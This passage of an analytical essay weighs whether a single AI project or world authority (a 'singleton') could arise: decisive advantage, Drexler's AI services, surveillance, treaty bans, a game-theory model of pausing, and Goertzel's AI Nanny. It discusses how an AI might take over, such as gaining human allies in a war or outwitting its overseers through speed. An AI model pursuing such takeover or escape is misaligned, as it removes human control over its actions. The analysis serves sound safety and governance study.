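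Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect the opposite. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner asserts that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. According to Amadori and colleagues, he thinks a lead of months could be enough, because those months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. His examples include superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The drones and interceptors require an industrial explosion as well as an intelligence explosion, which would give a follower more time.

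One estimate from KatjaGrace's reading group on Bostrom's book was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A participant thought this requirement was too strict, since a team could take over by beating the main armies or by stealing wealth faster than others created it. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold rise would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

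Christiano also thought AI looked better suited to production than to war. If one firm came to dominate the economy, he thought others were much more likely to seize its assets by force than it was to start stealing theirs. But if the ability to do AI research abruptly became the most valuable resource in the world, he thought a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might find itself with 90 per cent. He agreed with Bostrom that very rapid change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most people, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

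The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the group's best example of a small force defeating a large one. A few hundred men overthrew the Aztec empire, and another small force overthrew the Incas. Other participants pointed out that disease did much of the damage and that local rebels joined the Spaniards in large numbers. Someone later replied that an AI could find human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a world war and ending up in charge. That seems right, so the leading project's own resources are a poor guide to what it could achieve. But human allies would have their own armies and interests, and the AI would have to make sure they couldn't later turn on it.

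The outcome also depends on whether attack or defence takes more resources. If defence takes far fewer, a follower with a fifth of the leader's capability may hold out until it catches up. If attack takes fewer, the leader doesn't necessarily benefit, because a weaker party with a new biological weapon might be able to inflict terrible damage. To become supreme, the leader needs to disarm the others and survive whatever they do in the meantime.

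### Drexler's world of AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) doubts that an intelligence explosion needs a single self-improving machine. He treats AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of further services. AI research is itself a set of tasks that developers can automate one by one. Progress could become extremely fast because the tools for making AI keep improving, even if no tool redesigns itself or has plans for the world.

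In such a world, each system would be one of many with similar abilities, and the others combined would be far more capable than it. Drexler therefore separates "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards, from "superpowers", which Bostrom defines as abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. A superintelligence would have supercapabilities, but it would have superpowers only if nobody else had anything comparable. A single modern fighter jet would have been close to a superpower in 1910, but it isn't one now that several countries have hundreds.

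Drexler adds that people could use advanced services to prepare before anyone builds an independent superintelligent agent. AI teams would invent attacks and defences in simulations set up to favour the attackers. Security services would then deploy the successful defences with ample resources, watch for dangerous physical capabilities and block them. He notes that some practical operating systems already have mathematical proofs of their security. A superintelligent agent that appeared later would face defences that were equally intelligent and already in place.

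This is a strong reply to anyone who pictures one superintelligence among unaided humans, but a weaker reply to the worry that one group could own all the most capable systems. Drexler concedes that steeply accelerating progress, driven by private and rapidly improving tools, could open wide gaps between competing groups and concentrate the strongest capabilities in one of them. A thousand separate services owned by one company or government could serve its ambitions as well as one machine could.

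His prepared world may also be closer to a singleton than it first appears. Its security services would have to restrain any hostile actor, whatever its aims, which requires surveillance and enforcement nearly everywhere. If one authority directed these services, it would have much of the power that Bostrom's definition requires. For the world to stay multipolar, several independent authorities would have to run the services, and each would need protection from the others'.

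### Pre-emption and restraint

Rivals who expect to lose have a reason to act early, and mutual sabotage relies on the same incentive. Drexler thinks it would be difficult to take control of the world, openly or by stealth, without first provoking effective opposition from powerful actors. In the hyperbolic example, the follower has three-quarters of the leader's capability a year before the singular date and less than a fortieth at the end, so an attack is most likely to work long before the leader looks invincible.

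It is hard to know when that moment has come. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. A false alarm could cause a government to miss a real breakaway or attack. They add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

A leader that nobody stops may still choose not to rule. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike on the Soviet Union. The American government instead proposed the Baruch plan in 1946. The United States would have given up its monopoly to an international agency, and the great powers would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he saw that the other members could easily outvote him. Bostrom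 thinks a machine might lack human restraints such as fear of risk, moral rules, confusion about the consequences and trouble coordinating a takeover.

Many plans for a restrained leader involve preventing others from catching up. Kokotajlo suggests that a project with a well-behaved AI could help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects. Aschenbrenner, as Amadori and colleagues quote him, proposes that the United States wait until its victory is clear, then offer its adversaries non-interference and a share of the benefits if they agree not to spread the technology. On the ability definition, the United States would already head a singleton if it could impose its will on everyone, even if it chose not to and offered generous terms.

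A leader could also choose not to stop its rivals. The United States never stopped the Soviet bomb project, and its nuclear monopoly ended after four years. An AI project that behaved the same way might for a few months have the power to rule the world, leave it unused, and then face an equal rival.

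## Whether a singleton can exist without an intelligence explosion

If machine intelligence levels off early, AI projects may never get far enough ahead of one another for one to rule the world. Yosarian2, a commenter on AlexMennen's *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (2017), concluded that without an explosion there would probably be no singleton. If somebody builds an AI about as intelligent as a human, better at some things and worse at others, and progress then stalls, companies would probably sell many such systems worldwide for different purposes. People with brain-computer interfaces might also keep up with the machines for a time.

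AlexMennen agreed and added a similar argument to the post. AIs might gain a decisive advantage over humanity without being much good at designing better AIs, for instance by excelling at some other kind of engineering. But they would probably gain it slowly, so several might reach that point at about the same time, each able to defeat humanity but not the other AIs.

This is a good argument against one route to a singleton, in which a single AI outgrows everyone else. Under Bostrom's definition, humans could also form a singleton by uniting, conquering or policing one another, and a plateau in AI wouldn't prevent any of that and might even help. If every AI were only as clever as a person, a government that owned nine-tenths of the world's chips could still run nine times as many AIs as everyone else combined and use them to watch its citizens.

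### Union, conquest and a common code

Political union requires no new technology in principle. Bostrom thinks support for a singleton could grow gradually if problems that only a singleton can solve became more pressing, and that a war fought with weapons of mass destruction might speed this up. The League of Nations and the United Nations, the most ambitious attempts so far, each followed a world war. They show that catastrophes can produce new institutions, but neither institution was supreme, because the member states kept their armies. A union whose largest member could leave with its army would not yet be a singleton.

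Conquest requires a large lead, but that lead need not come from an intelligence explosion. Bostrom mentions molecular nanotechnology, which would build things with atomic precision, as another possible source. Turchin and colleagues list a possibility closer to present technology. A nuclear power could use narrow AI (AI that is good only at particular tasks) to improve its ability to strike first, then unify the world before anyone builds a superintelligence. It would not have to keep extending its lead, because it could use the lead once to disarm everyone else and then forbid them to rearm. Doubts about whether even a superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence apply more strongly to this conqueror, which would have to find its rivals' nuclear-armed submarines without a superintelligence's help.

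A common moral code could also spread without an intelligence explosion. Its followers would need to catch people who broke it, and AI at or below human level could provide cheap monitoring.

### Surveillance and Tegmark's "1984"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload what they record. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and alerts a human officer if the activity looks suspicious. The officer can speak to the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. The software only has to recognise what people are doing, so the system doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence.

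Surveillance of this kind protects a ruler from domestic challengers, but not from foreign ones. Ten states could each watch their own citizens perfectly and still go to war with one another. Bostrom points out that stronger social control may have made wars worse, because the bloodiest wars depended on states that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Surveillance is therefore more useful for keeping a singleton in power than for creating one. A conqueror or a world federation could use it to stop revolts before they began.

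*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises Tegmark's "1984" scenario as a human-led Orwellian surveillance state that bans certain kinds of AI research and permanently halts progress towards superintelligence. People do what the Gatekeeper does in another of Tegmark's scenarios. If the state governs the whole world, it is a singleton on both the ability and the exercise definitions, because nobody can overthrow it and it runs people's lives. But it is an organisation of human beings, not a superintelligence. It came to power without an intelligence explosion, and it prevents one from happening later.

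To be a singleton, a state has to cover the whole world. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three superstates fight one another endlessly, and none of them is a singleton. They could all ban the same research, but each would be tempted to cheat to win the war.

In Tegmark's "Reversion" scenario, people prevent superintelligence by returning to a pre-technological society like that of the Amish. This needs no intelligence explosion either, but it may not involve a singleton. A government without aircraft or telephones could hardly stop people on another continent from building computers again, so the ban might last only as long as nearly everyone wanted it.

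### The vulnerable world

The main reason to want a state with such powers is that some future technology might be too dangerous without one. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

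His example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but in this history anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would make the same discovery, and governments couldn't confiscate all the glass and metal in the world. Some people would destroy cities for money, revenge or curiosity.

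Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

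A weapon that anyone can make requires better policing within states. If only one person in a million were determined to use it, the world would still contain about eight thousand such people. Domestic surveillance would not solve the problem of a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first, so Bostrom thinks such a weapon requires stronger global governance. An easily made pathogen that could kill billions would require both, because even one state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else.

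Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would be enough. Even doubling the world's altruism, from 1 to 2 per cent on his scale, would prevent disaster only where the private gain from using the technology fell between those two figures.

The global authority Bostrom has in mind would have to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction and control the most dangerous technologies, but it could leave states to disagree about other matters. It might therefore have no say over taxes, one of the powers in his definition of a singleton. Still, an authority that could reliably stop any great power from going to war would have to be stronger than all of them, and it is hard to see who could overthrow it. Bostrom adds that one superpower would suffice if it could impose a solution on the rest of the world in a dire emergency. On the ability definition,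 a superpower that could impose whatever it liked would be a singleton even before an emergency arose.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He also says his argument omits most of the objections to surveillance and world government, so it gives one reason to create them but doesn't settle whether we should.

The Cold War offers some evidence for each side. Bostrom notes that eliminating most nuclear weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars and greatly reduced the danger, yet governments achieved only limited disarmament. This suggests that voluntary agreements may fail against a worse technology. But civilisation survived the Cold War without a supreme authority, although Bostrom would attribute this to luck.

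### Whether a ban on superintelligence needs a world government

If superintelligence is a black ball, a worldwide ban would be one way to deal with it. Turchin and colleagues compare an agency that could enforce such a ban to a world government, and they think a ban on self-improving AI would be unworkable in a divided world without one. They also think few people would support such a government unless there were first a spectacular accident, such as an AI-based virus hijacking hundreds of aircraft and crashing them into nuclear power plants.

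They also describe a weaker arrangement in which the most developed countries each pass similar laws, and coalitions like the one that invaded Iraq in 2003 enforce them against smaller states. Such a coalition might stop a small country from building a superintelligence, but it would be much less likely to stop a great power that changed its mind.

The opposing view is that a treaty can bind states on one matter and leave them sovereign on everything else. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes an international agreement to limit the computing power that goes into AI. It would begin with the United States and China each deciding, for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence. Aguirre says in a note that sovereign nations could enforce the rules themselves, as they do under many treaties, so no global body would have to.

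One of his limits would initially cap the total computation that goes into any AI model's output at 10^27 operations. The other would initially cap the speed at which a model runs at 10^20 operations per second. A system running constantly at the second limit would reach the first in about 116 days. Developers would have to start reporting at a hundredth of either limit.

Aguirre thinks governments could verify compliance without watching the whole population, because very few companies make the necessary hardware. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, makes the vast majority of the chips. The chips could also help with enforcement. A chip that responds to a signal within a thousandth of a second can't be more than about 150 kilometres away, since nothing travels faster than light, so inspectors could use several stations to locate it. Chips could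 also be designed to connect only to others on an approved list, or to stop working unless they regularly received a new licence.

Whoever issues the licences would have considerable power. Aguirre expects that, by default, this would be the company that sells the chips, but he suggests that chips could require signatures from several parties. If the United States, China and three other governments each held a key, and a chip needed signatures from any three of the five, no single government could switch off the others' computers. The limits would have to fall as hardware and algorithms improved, so the agreement would also need some way to settle disputes about them.

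The disagreement is partly about how strong the ban has to be. If it only has to work while the great powers support it, sovereign states can enforce it themselves without a singleton. If it has to work even when the most powerful state wants to break it, somebody must be able to coerce that state, which would take something close to the world government that Turchin and colleagues describe, because a great power might evade chip licences by making its own chips.

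A successful treaty could therefore prevent superintelligence for decades without creating a singleton. Nuclear weapons are an encouraging but imperfect precedent. Bostrom observes that only nine states have them, partly because of treaties, and that nobody believes any private group ever has. But limiting superintelligence to nine states would not be enough if a single superintelligence could cause a disaster.

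A ban on superintelligence would not rule out other kinds of singleton. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre warns that a few companies, or governments seeking to maintain their control, could still concentrate power by using the weaker AI systems that the ban allowed.

### When two states would choose to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to ask whether rival states might stop without anyone forcing them. Aguirre co-wrote the preprint, which has not been peer reviewed. In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but a win carries a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states. A state that pauses gives up speed in return for complete safety.

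A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. Each state loses C in a catastrophe, and C can be greater than 1 because losing civilisation may be much worse than losing a race. The extra speed from racing makes victory much more likely when technological uncertainty, σ, is small, but the result depends more on luck when σ is large.

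For two evenly matched states, pausing is the best response to a rival that pauses if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ))/2 − 1

and it is the best response even to a rival that races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1)/2 − 1

The table gives the smallest C that satisfies each condition, in units of the value of a safe win.

| | Pausing is best if the rival pauses | Pausing is best even if the rival races |
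|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the harm would be more than 8.9 times that value, both pause whatever the other does. In between, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races otherwise. With more uncertainty, pausing becomes attractive at a much lower level of harm, because racing is less likely to bring victory.

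An uneven race has the additional danger that the follower may keep racing after the leader pauses. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time if both make the same choice. The leader pauses whenever C is above about 1.4, even if its rival races. But the follower races against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of overtaking. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

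No third party has authority over the two states in this model. They pause only because it is in their interest, and either would start racing again if it came to believe a catastrophe would be less damaging. Such a moratorium could be completely effective for years even if no one had the power to enforce it, so it would not be a singleton.

The model's moratorium is a safer way of reaching superintelligence rather than a permanent ban, because if both states pause, one of them still wins safely and collects the winner's payoff. When W is 1, the winner takes everything and might then form a singleton itself.

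The model's practical value depends on how governments judge the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing expert statements, safety institutes founded by several governments, and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They concede that there still seems to be little room for a moratorium. The model assumes only two players and a single decision, whereas real states could watch each other and change course repeatedly.

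### The 2026 accord and the US–China dialogue

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to supervise the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law, does not create a common government-appointed auditor and does not specify a single testing method.

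Its title is also misleading to anyone who uses "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an executive order issued the same day told the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The accord covers present AI models and doesn't forbid building something far more intelligent than humans.

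The government followed up on 4 October, when Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that task force officials have since met the companies that signed. A deadline may make outside audits more likely, but it gives the United States no authority over foreign governments or their laboratories. The accord creates no agency that could prevent every threat to its supremacy or control the major features of the world, so it is far from forming a singleton.

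The United States also announced an AI dialogue with China in September, along with a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios. The next exchange was due by November. The dialogue is useful only because neither government can tell the other what to do. In a singleton, one authority could settle their disputes. Even if the talks led to a treaty on AI, the two states would remain separate sovereign powers unless the treaty created an authority that both had to obey.

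### A singleton that comes first

A singleton meant to control an intelligence explosion would probably have to exist before the explosion began. Bostrom warns that negotiating an international agreement can take decades and that building a worldwide surveillance system would take many years, while a dangerous technology might arrive with only days or hours of warning. He suggests building the surveillance system in advance and keeping it mostly unused, though he recognises that somebody could later use it for oppression.

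A singleton that formed before an intelligence explosion could forbid one permanently, as the state in Tegmark's "1984" does, or merely delay it. Aguirre wants humanity to keep the option of building more powerful systems later, after it understands them much better and has discussed the choice worldwide. Sovereign states could keep that option open only as long as they agreed, but a world government could do so for a century if its own politics remained stable.

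Or the singleton could direct an intelligence explosion itself. With no competing projects, it could test each generation of AI for as long as it liked before starting the next. Bostrom thinks that strong enough policing and global governance together would make it safe to continue developing technology even in a vulnerable world.

But superintelligence differs from most dangerous technologies because it might take control of the government that built it. A world government with no outside rivals could create a rival in its own laboratory. To remain supreme, the government would have to be able to stop the machine at every stage of its growth, even when it was much more intelligent than anyone in the government.

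## The case for a controller whose own intelligence is held down

A government that wanted a machine's help in keeping order, but feared the machine might take over, could build one and stop it from growing much more intelligent. Ben Goertzel proposed roughly this in 2011. He thought nobody could predict how an intelligence explosion would turn out, and that a machine only somewhat more intelligent than people could keep the world safe while they learned how to manage an explosion. Whether this would work depends on why an explosion is hard to predict, because there are at least four reasons and limiting the machine's intelligence addresses some of them much better than others.

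### Why an intelligence explosion would be hard to predict

Vinge first wrote about the singularity in print in January 1983, in an opinion piece for *Omni*, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes the passage, in which he describes a stone wall across our view of the future and compares the arrival of greater intelligence to the centre of a black hole. Ten years later, Vinge reported that science-fiction writers were already running into the wall. They could once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now led them to the unknowable much sooner.

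A wall sounds like a single obstacle, but several different things could block the view.

Change might come too fast for anyone to oversee. Vinge imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers. He has about 114 years to plan for every hour that passes for them, so he could probably persuade them to release him even if he were no cleverer than they are. Vinge calls this advantage in speed "weak superhumanity". A committee with enough time could understand everything such a mind did, but the mind would have finished acting before the committee first met.

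A mind might also be too far above ours for us to foresee what it would do. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He uses "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs from ours in more than speed. He thinks most speculation about superintelligence considers only fast minds, and that we would better predict what would follow by thinking about strong superhumanity.

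We can still predict some things about a superior mind. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considers the chess champion Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell them apart by their moves. In any position he would guess the move that looked best to him, whoever was playing. But he can expect Kasparov to win. A spectator might have little idea which of thirty legal moves Kasparov will choose and reasonably give him a 90 per cent chance of winning the game. Many different sequences of moves end in a win, and the stronger player is better at finding one whatever the opponent does.

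This forecast depends on knowing what Kasparov wants. A reader commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* contrasts him with a pinball machine. Someone who knew the odds at each bounce could work out that the ball would reach the bottom, but the reader thinks that knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's choices wouldn't reveal the result unless one also knew he was trying to win. In fact, complete odds for every possible position would be enough, but no spectator has them, and knowing his aim makes up for that.

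So if we knew a superintelligence's goal, we might foresee that it would succeed without foreseeing how. Transpolitica gives a cruder example, a nuclear bomb whose trigger depends on radioactive decay. We can predict that the explosion will be devastating without being able to predict when it will happen.

Goertzel is less hopeful about predicting a superhuman machine's behaviour from its goals. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) disagree about whether such a machine would be optimising anything. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research organisation, expected it to pursue some goal very efficiently. Goertzel replied that this is like a dog regarding a human as an "eating and mating power". The dog is right that people eat and mate, but it misses most of what they do. If Goertzel is right, we might be unable to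 tell what the machine was competing for, in which case a forecast of who would win would be useless.

The machine's goals might also change as it rewrites itself. If each rewrite independently has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the goals, the chance that they survive a hundred rewrites is about 37 per cent. Muehlhauser thinks an intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if they change. But it may fail, because a machine that designs a successor far more intelligent than itself faces much the same problem as its own designers did.

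Goertzel has another reason to think goals would shift. He expects intelligence and goals to influence each other in practice, so that a superintelligence built only to calculate the digits of pi would very likely end up pursuing something less idiotic. Muehlhauser couldn't see why a machine would judge its own final goal stupid, and Goertzel admitted that his views rested partly on intuition. If he is right, we might not be able to predict what the machine would later pursue, even if its original goal were perfectly written.

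Competition is the remaining difficulty. Vinge argues that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition among people would favour the more dangerous versions. Governments that banned such machines would merely ensure that somebody else got them first. Even a person who fully understood every machine might be unable to predict the outcome of this competition, because it would depend on how the machines and their owners reacted to one another.

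Each of these problems can exist without the others. An AI that improved itself over three centuries would give people plenty of time to react, but might still end up with goals nobody had chosen. A thousand firms with AI systems no cleverer than their staff could produce a chaotic race, even if nothing in it was beyond human understanding.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, describes a machine with general intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would be connected to powerful surveillance systems covering the internet and the physical world. It would also control a huge number of robots and have links to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems.

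The machine would have an explicit set of goals and would choose whichever actions it calculated would serve them best. Its builders would give it:

- a strong inhibition against changing its goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its general intelligence
- an instruction to hand over the world, within 200 years, to an AI more intelligent than itself
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods such as food and housing
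- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- a strong inhibition against any action whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance
- a mandate to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel presents this as a sketch of a class of systems and expects a real one to differ from it. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. He admits that the 200-year figure is arbitrary.

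The nanny would do much more than the Gatekeeper, which only blocks other superintelligences. It would head a singleton on the ability definition, and probably on the exercise definition too, since it would run a large part of the economy. Goertzel accepts that installing it would require a world government, "sort of". Either one party would set it up without asking others, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they do now. He thinks these governments might cooperate once they saw how dangerous technology was becoming.

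His argument for trying to build a nanny has five premises.

1. Stopping the exponential advance of technology is impracticable, even if someone wanted to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. As technology advances, humans become less and less able to monitor its development around the world and prevent disasters.
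4. A nanny is a significantly easier technical problem than a technology with a predictably high chance of launching a full-scale, positive singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technologies is undesirable.

The fifth premise is a claim about what is good or bad. The others are factual claims, which Goertzel considers likely but not certain.

The nanny would itself restrict technology, so Goertzel's point in the first premise must be that people can't do this without one. Muehlhauser shares part of this pessimism. The opening of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) lists, among the points on which the two agree, that humans are unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily. Goertzel expects that if the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see an opportunity and not follow its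 example. Someone who thinks, as Aguirre does, that a treaty could limit the computing power used in AI would reject the premise and might see no need for a nanny.

The second and third premises resemble Bostrom's worry about a technology that lets almost anyone destroy a city. Goertzel's example is a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training who join forces with terrorists. He asks what they could do today, and after another couple of decades of exponential progress.

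These premises imply that the world is in danger and that a nanny is easier to build than a friendly superintelligence. They don't quite support the conclusion that building a nanny is a good idea, because an easier project can still be a terrible one. The argument also requires that a nanny would probably leave people better off than the realistic alternatives, which Goertzel tries to show by going through them.

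The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil proposed giving up only the most dangerous technologies. Goertzel doubts that government regulators could enforce this without a nanny, because regulators are slow and technology keeps getting cheaper and easier to misuse. He thinks giving up technology more broadly, as Bill Joy and Bill McKibben favour, would fail because many states and companies would refuse to join. Yudkowsky's plan was to build a superintelligence whose goals would stay friendly to humans as it rewrote itself. Goertzel would welcome such a machine but says nobody has any idea how to make one.

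Goertzel doesn't like his own proposal. He says he hates bosses and bureaucracies, but he thinks the world would be worse without governments, and he puts the nanny in the same category. Government is a better precedent for the nanny's purpose than for its design, because people can vote out, overthrow or wait out a bad government, but not a machine that controls the robots and watches everyone.

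The following year, in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel widened the proposal to include a nanny that prevents the singularity permanently. That version conflicts with his fifth premise, so anyone who supports it needs a different argument. Goertzel was responding to David Chalmers, who suggested that if no singularity occurs in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is "motivational defeaters", meaning that humanity or human-level AI might abandon the effort to create a much greater intelligence. Goertzel offers the nanny as one plausible way this could happen.

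In *The Singularity*, Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion. A nanny would prevent one by breaking the chain of ever more intelligent systems, but it might allow impressive progress in medicine, manufacturing and energy, as long as nobody used that progress to build minds much more intelligent than existing ones.

### The surge

Goertzel hopes the nanny would limit the singularity to what the philosopher Max More calls a "surge". In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), More distinguishes a surge from two other meanings of "singularity": a horizon beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future, and a runaway process in which AI systems leave humans behind.

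In a surge, progress keeps accelerating, but its rate doesn't have to approach infinity. The human condition changes very rapidly by historical standards, though not all at once. People may be at different stages, and More thought it fairly likely that people would live much longer before anyone became superintelligent. He expected the change no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100. He also warned that belief in a sudden, inevitable singularity could become a substitute for religious salvation and persuade people that they don't have to take responsibility for the future.

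Kurzweil thought a surge fitted his forecasts. He claimed that computing power per dollar had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2002. In Ord's terms, growth of this kind is faster than exponential but not necessarily singular. Kurzweil added that people with enhanced minds could understand changes that baffle us today, so the latest developments would always make sense to someone, even if that someone was a superintelligence.

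A surge would therefore make change easier to follow partly by making some people much more intelligent. Superintelligence is central to the surge More expects, and is its main driver. But Goertzel's nanny would put its own control at risk if it let humans or machines become more intelligent than itself, so a surge under a nanny would have to leave out a large part of what More expects. People might stop ageing and have everything they need, while the nanny kept the enhancement of minds below a limit.

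More also offered his surge as a forecast of the most likely course of events if no disaster or cultural rebellion intervened. If he was right, the world might get a gradual transition without a nanny, and the nanny's protection would be less valuable than Goertzel supposes. Goertzel's proposal makes the most sense to someone who expects an uncontrolled singularity to be much more abrupt than More did.

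### What the limit on intelligence makes more predictable

A nanny that couldn't quickly become more intelligent wouldn't produce a series of new versions, each appearing before people had understood the last. This would remove one way that change could outrun human oversight. If the nanny also stopped others from starting an intelligence explosion, research into greater intelligence could go no faster than the nanny allowed.

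Goertzel's list forbids only *rapid* changes to the nanny's intelligence, and even slow growth adds up over 200 years. On any scale where percentages make sense, growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply its intelligence by about 7, 2 per cent by about 52 and 5 per cent by more than 17,000, though each year's change might look harmless. To impose a real ceiling, designers would have to limit the total growth as well as the rate, and they would need a way to measure intelligence, which researchers still lack.

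A limit on intelligence also doesn't limit speed. To watch several billion people and direct the world's robots, the nanny would have to make an enormous number of decisions at once. It might think no more deeply in 2150 than in 2050 and still act far too quickly for people to approve each decision. Vinge's prisoner could outwit his jailers through speed alone. People could review the nanny's decisions afterwards or set general rules for it, but either would require the nanny to cooperate.

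Limiting the nanny's intelligence does little to narrow the gap between its mind and ours. Apes can't foresee a vaccination programme, a land sale or a change in hunting law, although any of these may decide whether they survive. If the nanny were as far above us as we are above apes, we might be just as unable to understand many of its reasons. It would arguably count as a superintelligence, even though Goertzel calls it "mildly superhuman". Its mind would be less alien than one produced by a long intelligence explosion, but people might not notice the difference.

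A lower limit on the nanny's intelligence would make it easier to understand but also easier to outwit. Goertzel needs it to be clever enough to supervise all of humanity, so the limit can't be set below that level.

The chess example suggests that people could still predict the nanny's results if they knew its goals. They might be confident that it would prevent a biological attack without knowing how. This is a real benefit, but it may not be enough. People living under a nanny would care far more about how it achieved its goals than a spectator cares which pieces Kasparov sacrifices to win, because the nanny's methods could harm them. Goertzel's rule against actions that a strong majority would oppose should exclude the worst methods, but it wouldn't protect a minority whom most people were willing to sacrifice.

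Limiting the nanny's intelligence should do more to keep its goals from changing. It wouldn't radically rewrite itself many times, so it would have far fewer opportunities to lose its goals by accident. It would also be explicitly inhibited from altering them. Goertzel dismisses the fear that it would become a selfish dictator. He argues that "power corrupts" is a claim about human psychology, and sees no reason to expect the same of a machine built to pursue certain goals.

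This is hard to reconcile with what he told Muehlhauser in 2012. If a superintelligence could drop the goal of calculating pi, why couldn't the nanny drop the goal of looking after us? He could answer that the nanny's goals are sensible, and that it never becomes intelligent enough, or rewrites itself radically enough, to discard them. That is plausible, but it works only if the nanny stays below the level at which such changes begin, and nobody knows what that level is.

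The meaning of a goal can also change while its wording stays the same. The nanny must consider what "a strong majority of humans" would oppose. Goertzel hopes that people will eventually be able to copy themselves, and wants several copies of himself. If one person makes a million copies, the nanny will have to decide whether he now has a million votes. A few such decisions might greatly change how the nanny governs.

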